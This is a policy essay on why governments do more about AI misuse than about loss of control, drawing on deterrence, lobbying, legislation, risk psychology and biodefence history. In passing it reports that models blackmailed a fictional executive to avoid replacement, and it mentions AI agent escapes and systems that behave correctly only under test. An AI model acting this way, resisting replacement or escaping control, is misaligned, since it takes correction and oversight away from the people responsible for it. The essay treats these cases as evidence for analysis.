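In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues reverse the usual argument. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence gives its rivals good reason to stop it. If it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.

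Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack because the other would retaliate. A state would start by spying on its rival's project. If it found something alarming, it could secretly corrupt the training process so that the finished model performed poorly. It could then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, in an extreme case, bomb the building. They think data centres are so hard to protect that this standoff already exists by default.

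In the two-state model, such a threat lowers the expected payoff from racing. When L is 2, racing yields 2 more than caution, so a state that expected to lose more than 2 from sabotage would choose caution. The threat has to be credible as well as large, because a 50% chance of losing 3 is an expected loss of only 1.5, which would not be enough.

The proposal's weak point is the credibility of its threat. A government would have to notice a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from ordinary commercial training, which may use the same chips in the same buildings. AI also improves gradually, so a state racing ahead could take many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and an agreed scale of responses to reduce misunderstandings, and would put large data centres far from cities. These measures require substantial cooperation between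 rivals, but the proposal is attractive mainly because it seems to work without lengthy negotiations.

Deterrence would also do little about passive loss of control. If both countries gradually handed their economies and armed forces over to AI systems, neither would be making the kind of bid for dominance that would prompt the other to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe competition as a cause of this dependence, because a company or army that refused to use AI would fall behind.

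A standoff also cannot last forever. A deterrent with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 years. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the standoff they describe should not continue for decades, and want states to use the time to develop ways of checking on one another. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) recommends better relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security" on nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones argues that the rival powers' strategic cultures gave deterrence an intellectual justification and obscured the case for putting humanity's survival first.

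### What Soviet-American arms control shows

Bitter rivals have sometimes agreed to limit their own weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against each other's missiles. Each accepted that it would remain vulnerable, because a state with effective defences might be tempted to strike first. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors watch. Belfield cites the limits on missile defence as an example of the great-power cooperation that Sears was looking for.

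The two-state model leaves out this possibility because its states choose only once. Real governments choose again every year and can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. When L is 2, a state that cheats gains 2 in the first year, since it gets +1 instead of −1. If the other state then races too, the state that cheated loses 3 in every later year, since it gets −4 instead of −1. Keeping the agreement is then better even for a government that cares only half as much about each year as about the one before.

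That calculation assumes that the other state would notice the cheating and that a year's head start would not be decisive. Both assumptions were reasonable for missiles during the Cold War. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and a few dozen extra missiles would not have let either side win a nuclear war. But if superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage, the other state could not punish the cheating later. Leaders who believe this have much more reason to race than leaders who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies.

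The history of biological weapons shows that states can cheat on a treaty when cheating is hard to detect. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States did so in its own interest, to make its adversaries less likely to acquire them, and other countries also benefited. The convention that followed in 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

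AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect, because the largest data centres are visible from space, but satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call the idea speculative, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector. The American and Chinese promise on nuclear launch is much easier to keep, because neither side has to give up an advantage.

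### When misuse also divides rivals

The misuse half of the model is also too simple, since it assumes that a state gets the full benefit of its own defences. An attacker might buy DNA from a country that does not screen orders, or download an AI model that a foreign company has released to the public. Suppose that guarding still costs 1 but averts a loss of only 0.8 at home and another 0.8 in the other state. A self-interested state would not guard, although each would be better off by 0.6 if both did. Misuse then creates the same trap as loss of control, and governments would need to cooperate.

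Rival states have the best chance of cooperating against terrorists, whom they all fear. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this cooperation to the effort to keep uranium and plutonium out of terrorists' hands, and propose tracking advanced AI chips in a similar way. Measures aimed at a rival can also help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes companies protect their models from Chinese spies. This protection also makes the models harder for terrorists to steal.

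Cooperation is much harder when a government is behind the attack, as Anthropic suspected China was in the 2025 case involving its coding tool. An agreement to end such operations would require each state to give up intelligence it values and trust its rivals to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause on AI development for a similar reason, since armed forces want the hacking abilities that would trigger the pause. Rivalry therefore helps explain why countries build their own cyber defences, but it does not make misuse in general easy to agree on.

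The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is some evidence against the claim that fear of China rules out any slowdown. However, officials used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, so rivalry may have motivated the withdrawal too.

### Alignment research as a test of the explanation

Rivalry gives governments a reason to resist limits on development, but not to neglect alignment research. A country that learned how to make AI systems reliable would not fall behind by doing so, and might get ahead.

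CNAS applies this argument to the armed forces. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a more capable version may hit them more efficiently. Testing may miss the fault, because the system can behave correctly in familiar conditions and go wrong only in battle, where an enemy is trying to deceive it. Commanders will also hesitate to give an AI system access to secret data or control of operations unless they trust it. CNAS therefore expects that poor alignment could replace lack of ability as the main limit on military use of AI.

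Rivalry with China can explain why the United States resists a pause in AI development, but not why visible American funding for alignment research is only about $4 million a year. This research would strengthen American forces, so a government that cared only about beating China would have good reason to fund it generously. Officials may doubt that misalignment is a serious problem, or assume that AI companies will solve it for them.

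## The view that AI companies shape which risks governments address

AI companies have the money, expertise and access needed to influence which risks governments address, and rules against misuse often cost them less than rules against loss of control would. They clearly influence policy, but it is less clear that they steer it away from loss of control in particular, because people close to the industry have also resisted measures against AI-assisted hacking, and some company leaders have asked for limits on their own most advanced systems.

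### What companies know and what rules cost them

Governments need companies' help to learn about frontier models. CAISI and AISI rely on voluntary access, and few officials have trained a large model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, but the companies supplying that expertise have a stake in the outcome.

This dependence could affect the two risks differently. Officials mainly need the finished model and good questions to find out whether it will help someone make a weapon. Finding out whether it deceived its developer during training, or how it behaves when the company uses it internally, also requires records that only the company has. A company can allow the weapons test and withhold those records.

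Measures against misuse and loss of control also place different burdens on AI companies. Many defences against misuse are the responsibility of others, such as DNA suppliers or hospitals that have to fix their software. Those that apply to AI companies are often added after training, like a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Rules against loss of control would more often restrict training itself, or a company's use of its own models for research.

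Suppose a new model brings in $500 million a month. A filter that costs $30 million a year to run and reduces sales by 1% would cost the company $90 million a year in total. A three-month delay while researchers check the model for deception would cost $1.5 billion if customers go elsewhere in the meantime.

### Agenda-setting, information management and lobbying

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues examine in detail how companies exert influence. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

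Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, means influencing which problems officials discuss. Companies hold workshops for policymakers on which AI risks matter most, and publish safety policies that officials may take as a starting point for regulation. Some also press for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on general-purpose models. Such rules mainly affect the people who deploy or misuse a system, whereas loss of control may start with how the developer trained it.

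Information management (9 interviews) means controlling what officials know. One expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also publicise selected examples of responsible behaviour to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. Wei and colleagues classify both agenda-setting and information management as information capture, in which an industry shapes the information policymakers rely on.

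Advocacy (13 interviews), which includes lobbying, is more direct. Company representatives ask officials for a particular outcome, often in private meetings. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues.

The interview study defines influence as regulatory capture only when it produces a policy against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had reached that point. The interview counts show how many experts considered a channel of influence important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers.

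Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles. The most common justification they found was that regulation stifles innovation. But the results depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected themselves, but only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

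### What lobbying and campaign records show

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That total is about three quarters of what CAISI receives in a year. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

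Campaign donations are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts them at more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the November midterm elections. Political groups funded by the industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

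That money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the closest general-election races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that contested general-election races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending by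 late October.

Lobbying records show who paid, how much, and which bills and agencies the lobbyists worked on. American rules do not require filings to state whether a company supported a bill, or how it divided its spending between misuse and loss of control. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic publicly asks for more regulation, but the totals alone could make it look like the stronger opponent.

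Some of the lobbying also concerned data centres. Rising spending does not prove that lobbying works, because companies may spend more when they expect new rules. Donations to groups that hide their donors are harder to trace, and an executive's phone call to the president may leave no public record.

### California's SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is more informative because it covered both misuse and loss of control, and companies took public positions on it. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill aimed to prevent mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

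OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several in August. They dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it.

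Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Company pressure had already weakened the bill and may have contributed to the veto, but some academics and members of Congress had also opposed it.

The August changes weakened enforcement against both misuse and loss of control. The main disputes were about developers' liability, openly released models and whether a state should regulate AI at all. If companies had mainly wanted the state to focus on misuse, they could have backed a version of the bill limited to weapons and cyberattacks.

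### The order that Trump postponed in May 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives on May 21, 2026. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Sacks reportedly raised concerns that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice and slow American AI development.

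Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives Zuckerberg and Sacks a key role in the lobbying. Musk denied killing the order, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026).

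The industry was therefore divided. Trump may also have needed little persuading, since one of Axios' sources thought he delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical version, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a limited release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
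| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| What the tests measure | Hacking ability | Hacking ability |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST |
| Loss of control | No provision | No provision |

The objectors got the government's access cut by 60 days, though some in the industry had wanted it limited to 14 days. A former counsel to Vice President Vance, now at BGR, called the change a minor win for the industry and thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the overall dispute.

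The episode shows that a few people with access to the president could delay even a voluntary measure against hacking. The draft order had no provision on loss of control to remove, and the episode does not show that companies had kept one out. Officials may have omitted it for their own reasons.

The draft did favour AI developers in another way. Under it, prosecutors were to pursue people who misuse AI, but the companies that build it could decline testing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Sacks had argued for strengthening American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

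The industry's influence also had limits, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models that June showed.

### Companies that warn about loss of control

Company leaders have helped to publicise the most extreme risks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Two weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models.

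AI companies also publish much of the evidence of misaligned behaviour. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its own Claude Opus 4 and several competitors' models had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A company that wanted officials to ignore misalignment would be unlikely to publish such results.

Delaying a product can cost a company much more than signing a statement. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic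 will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

Both measures are voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily check when the training would otherwise have begun. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessment, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

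On the same day, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. He and Brockman want AI companies to agree on those limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement could slow AI development, but the companies would still set the terms.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics such as the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argue that talk of extreme risk benefits AI companies. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Fear of a future catastrophe can also distract officials from present harms, such as surveillance or biased hiring software, and make AI developers seem indispensable as advisers. Some critics add that expensive safety rules would shut out smaller competitors.

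The claim about competitors has less support. Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 worried that companies would secure rules that were too weak, or no rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades.

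The critics' argument also makes the gap harder to explain. If companies gained from government action on extreme risk and had great influence, governments should have done more about loss of control. The argument explains the gap better if companies benefit from the warnings but resist the rules that would follow. OpenAI partly fits this pattern, since it suggested licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later. But a company can sincerely want federal rules and still object to a state law.

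### Which rules companies resist

| Measure | Risk | Who would bear most of the cost | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory DNA screening | Misuse | DNA suppliers and their customers | Executives from four AI developers in favour |
| Voluntary hacking tests, May 2026 draft | Misuse | AI developers | Divided |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Both | AI developers | Mostly opposed |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Both | AI developers | Anthropic in favour |

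Four cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that companies' resistance to a rule depends more on whom it burdens than on which risk it addresses. AI executives readily supported compulsory screening of other companies' products. The hacking tests were voluntary and aimed at misuse, yet they met resistance because they might have delayed releases or led to licensing.

Even so, companies that resisted all costly rules equally could hinder action on loss of control more than action on misuse. Governments can do a lot about misuse without burdening AI developers, but they can do much less about loss of control without access to the developers' models, records and training plans. Company influence could therefore widen the gap even if no executive wanted governments to ignore loss of control.

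This kind of influence does not explain why governments spend so little on alignment research, since that spending would cost the companies nothing. It better explains the lack of binding rules, and the appeals of November 2026 offer a way to test that explanation. If company resistance has been the main obstacle, governments should find it easier to pass limits on frontier AI now that the heads of two leading developers say they want them.

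## The view that unprecedented risks are easy to neglect

Officials might neglect loss of control because nobody has lived through it, even if no company has lobbied them. Psychologists have found several biases that could lead people to underrate such a risk. The experiments are fairly convincing about ordinary people, but most Americans already say they are worried about AI escaping human control. If psychology explains why governments act less on loss of control than on misuse, it must be mainly the psychology of officials, and there is much less evidence about how they think.

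### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut availability in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of names and said whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. About 80% of the listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to remember.

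A minister thinking about AI-assisted hacking can probably recall a hospital or a government department that had to shut down its systems. Nobody has a comparable memory of permanently losing control of AI. But films have supplied fictional examples for decades, and many people in an international poll described by GZERO Media (2026) were anxious about AI that "takes control". If fictional examples affect people's judgment of risk as remembered events do, they could lead people to overestimate the risk of losing control rather than neglect it.

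### Intended harm and accidents

People also tend to think deliberate harm does more damage than accidental harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske of Princeton University. Participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Those who learned that he had chosen a bad investment on purpose, to get people to work harder, thought the pay cut hurt families more, although the sum was the same.

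In another experiment, 55 people read about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then briefly saw an itemised list of the damage and estimated the total. The correct total was $2,862. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, people who believed he had done it by accident guessed $2,753 on average, while those who believed he had done it deliberately guessed $5,120, 79% too high. In a similar test, paying people to be accurate did not remove the error.

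Officials who made this mistake would think a hospital shutdown was worse if a criminal caused it than if a stray AI agent did. Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers sometimes overspend on preventing murder and terrorism for this reason. However, their participants were adding up damage that had already happened, rather than judging how likely a future disaster was.

### Insensitivity to numbers

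Loss of control could kill far more people than most kinds of misuse, but large numbers have little effect on how much people care. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found something similar with human lives in 1997. They asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. People seemed to care more about the share of victims saved than the number.

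This habit could reverse the ranking of the two AI risks. In the earlier invented example, misuse had a 2% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people and loss of control would kill a billion, so loss of control ranked first if its chance was above 1 in 500,000. If officials' concern grew only with the square root of the death toll, 100 times as many deaths would feel ten times as bad, and officials would rank loss of control first only if its chance were above 1 in 5,000.

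### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, combined several of these ideas in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), which argues that societies mismanage rare catastrophes because they get no practice at dealing with them. In the "tragedy of the commons", by contrast, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can learn from bad years and agree on limits. With rare catastrophes, examples don't come to mind, huge death tolls numb people, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing a disaster that would destroy it anyway.

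Wiener thinks the strongest reason for acting early on an unprecedented risk is that people cannot learn about it from experience, rather than that it is uncertain. He also warns that a badly chosen precaution could create another catastrophic risk, so his theory does not support spending to prevent every feared disaster.

His article presents an argument, not an experiment, and research on ordinary disasters raises a doubt about it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in which a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness, not a lack of experience with disasters, explained why voters opposed spending on it. If the same is true of AI, telling officials about the benefits of preparing may do more to persuade them than living through a disaster would.

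Wiener also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes and less about familiar dangers. AI does not fit this prediction well, because the public is already worried about it.

### Dread and the polls

An older theory predicts that worry. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people had rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Two factors summarised most of the ratings:

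- **Dread:** people feel that the hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and often fatal.
- **Unfamiliarity:** the hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, and its effects may be delayed.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic found that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread.

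Loss of control should score high on both factors too. It is uncontrollable by definition, and nobody has seen it happen. Slovic's theory predicts strong public fear and demands for regulation, while the availability heuristic and Wiener's theory suggest neglect. A psychological explanation that can predict either result is weak unless it specifies which tendency will be stronger.

Polls support Slovic's prediction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers both risks, and *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Verasight) gives an earlier result on misuse.

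| Question | Answers | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important should keeping AI under human control be in the US government's approach to AI? | About 80% extremely or very important | 2,140 US adults, September 24–28, 2026 | Labow |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | US adults, results published September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
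| Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents | Same poll | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How concerned are you about cyberattacks with AI? | 32% extremely, 26% very, 27% somewhat | 1,509 US adults, July 30–August 4, 2025 | Verasight |

Adding up the answers gives 85% concerned about AI cyberattacks and 73% about human survival. These totals are not comparable, because the polls were a year apart and used different scales, and a cyberattack is much milder than the end of humanity. The survival question also did not specify whether AI would act alone or at someone's command. Some people may have taken "human control" to mean something like a bank clerk checking a computer's loan decision.

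The direct choice between people and agents is the best comparison, and misuse leads by 19 percentage points. Misuse also ranked high among the 16 worries in Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*, with misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. This fits Ames and Fiske's findings, but people could also have good reasons to worry more about misuse, since AI-assisted crime already has victims.

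Americans therefore worry more about misuse than loss of control, but the difference is too small to explain an executive order that covered hacking and left out loss of control. Their concern seems to extend to policy, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents, so it may overstate how worried people usually are.

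### Whether officials think like everyone else

Experiments on politicians suggest that officials are prone to these errors too, even though they have advisers and more time to study a problem. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to several common errors. They were more likely to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more likely to favour an option described as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the researchers worded the options.

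These results weaken the assumption that officials are more rational than voters. But the tasks did not test availability bias, reactions to intended harm or insensitivity to numbers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI policy. A preference for the status quo could explain why governments are slow to act on any new risk, including new kinds of misuse.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* offers more direct evidence on intended harm by comparing judges and attorneys, who assess it professionally, with people who had no legal training. All three groups rated intended harms as more severe than accidental ones, even though the researchers had matched the range of harm. Judges and attorneys rated intended harm about the same as the untrained group did but accidental harm as less severe, so the gap between the two was wider among the legal professionals.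 This is a reason to doubt that experience removes the tendency to see intended harm as worse, though officials who regulate AI are not judges.

### Why voters may reward the wrong spending

Politicians could also neglect a risk they understand well. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending.

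Preparedness was nevertheless a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value like this:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million.
3. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in that cycle.
4. Including later cycles, with allowance for interest and for the projects wearing out, raised the saving to about $15.

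These are average returns, and the next project might be less valuable than the ones the government had already chosen. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

This explanation works even if officials are unbiased. A president who judged every risk correctly but cared only about re-election would still put relief ahead of prevention. Voters need not be irrational either. They can see a relief cheque, but they can't easily see the flood damage that a stronger levee prevented, and a different president may be in office by the time the levee is needed.

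Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% would prioritize relief. The preference for prevention held up against arguments for relief, and state and local ballot measures on prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters cannot reward prevention because they hear less about it. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

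The two studies are compatible because people can want prevention without noticing who provides it. Something similar may be happening with AI. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but few could name an official who has funded alignment research.

Electoral incentives better explain why governments neglect prevention in general than why they prioritise misuse risks over loss of control. Screening DNA synthesis orders is also a form of preparedness, and voters won't notice the attacks it prevents. The theory fits hacking better, since attacks are frequent and people notice when a hospital's computers start working again.

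### Bias or reasoned judgement

Officials may also have considered loss of control carefully and decided that it can wait. They might think that today's systems are too weak to escape permanently, that nobody has shown which precautions would work, and that hackers are doing damage now. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's survey on AI and national security, a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Yet respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat. For at least some of them, being unaware of the risk cannot explain that ranking.

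It is hard to tell from the outside whether officials give a risk low priority because of bias or judgement. An experiment could help distinguish the two. Researchers would give all the officials the same factual briefing on both risks. One group would then read a vivid, openly fictional story about an escaped AI system, which contains no new evidence. Another would read a dull summary of a new test result that is real evidence of a higher risk of loss of control. A third would read nothing more. All the officials would privately estimate the risk, then publicly divide a budget.

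| Explanation | Effect of the vivid story | Effect of the dull evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Estimates and spending rise | Little change |
| Reasoned judgement | No change | Estimates rise, and spending may follow |
| Electoral incentives | Estimates stay the same, but spending rises if voters are likely to have heard the story | Estimates rise, but spending does not unless voters notice |

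A version of Ames and Fiske's experiment for AI harms would show officials the same itemised bill for damage to a hospital. Half would read that a criminal had used AI to cause the damage, and half that an AI agent had caused it without instructions. If the first group remembered a larger total, they would be making the same mistake as Ames and Fiske's participants.

Government responses to real incidents, such as the AI agent escapes of 2026, are harder to interpret because a government could be reacting to the vivid story or to the evidence the incident provides. What the government did a year later would be more revealing. If bias drove the response, attention should fade with the news coverage, but if officials learned something from the incident, their attention should last longer.

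## Whether governments favour attacks over accidents in biology too

Biology offers a partial test of these explanations, because a dangerous pathogen can reach the public through an attack or a laboratory accident, and both have killed people. If governments still do much more about attacks than accidents, a lack of evidence can't be the whole reason they neglect loss of control. The United States has spent far more on defence against attacks than on preventing accidents. Its rules are less one-sided, because since 2014 several administrations have restricted research that might cause a deadly accident.

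### The anthrax letters and the money that followed

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several media organisations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports 22 infections, five of them fatal. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

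Federal spending on defence against biological weapons almost quadrupled within a year. These totals come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007):

| Fiscal year | Total | Part for Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
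| 2005 | $9.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | |
| 2007 | $6.2 billion | |

The 2005 peak is partly an accounting effect. Sell and Watson (2013) explain in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* that Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy vaccines and drugs over ten years, and released it in three large instalments. BioShield did not spend each instalment in the year it arrived. One of its first big contracts, $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, was cancelled in 2006.

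Congress also changed the law quickly. In June 2002, eight months after the first death, it required every laboratory that held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register with the government. The FBI had to vet everyone with access, and keeping a select agent without registering became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The regulations also require laboratories to report accidental releases, so a law aimed at terrorists covers some accidents.

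The September 11 attacks also contributed to this response. The letters arrived just after them and were written to imitate Islamist extremists, so five deaths at a calmer time might have led to a much smaller response.

### A suspect inside the defence programme

The FBI concluded that the attacker was an American government scientist. By 2007 its genetic tests had traced the spores to a flask at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher who kept the flask, had worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before each mailing. According to the Department of Justice, his vaccine programme had been close to failure before the attacks and revived after them, and investigators considered this part of his motive.

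If the FBI was right, the attack that led to the expansion of biodefence came from a biodefence laboratory. But Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

By then the government had greatly increased the number of such laboratories. In fiscal 2002–2004 alone, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded construction of two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of the institute's work. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* that these facilities could make an attack more likely, because an attacker could get materials or training there.

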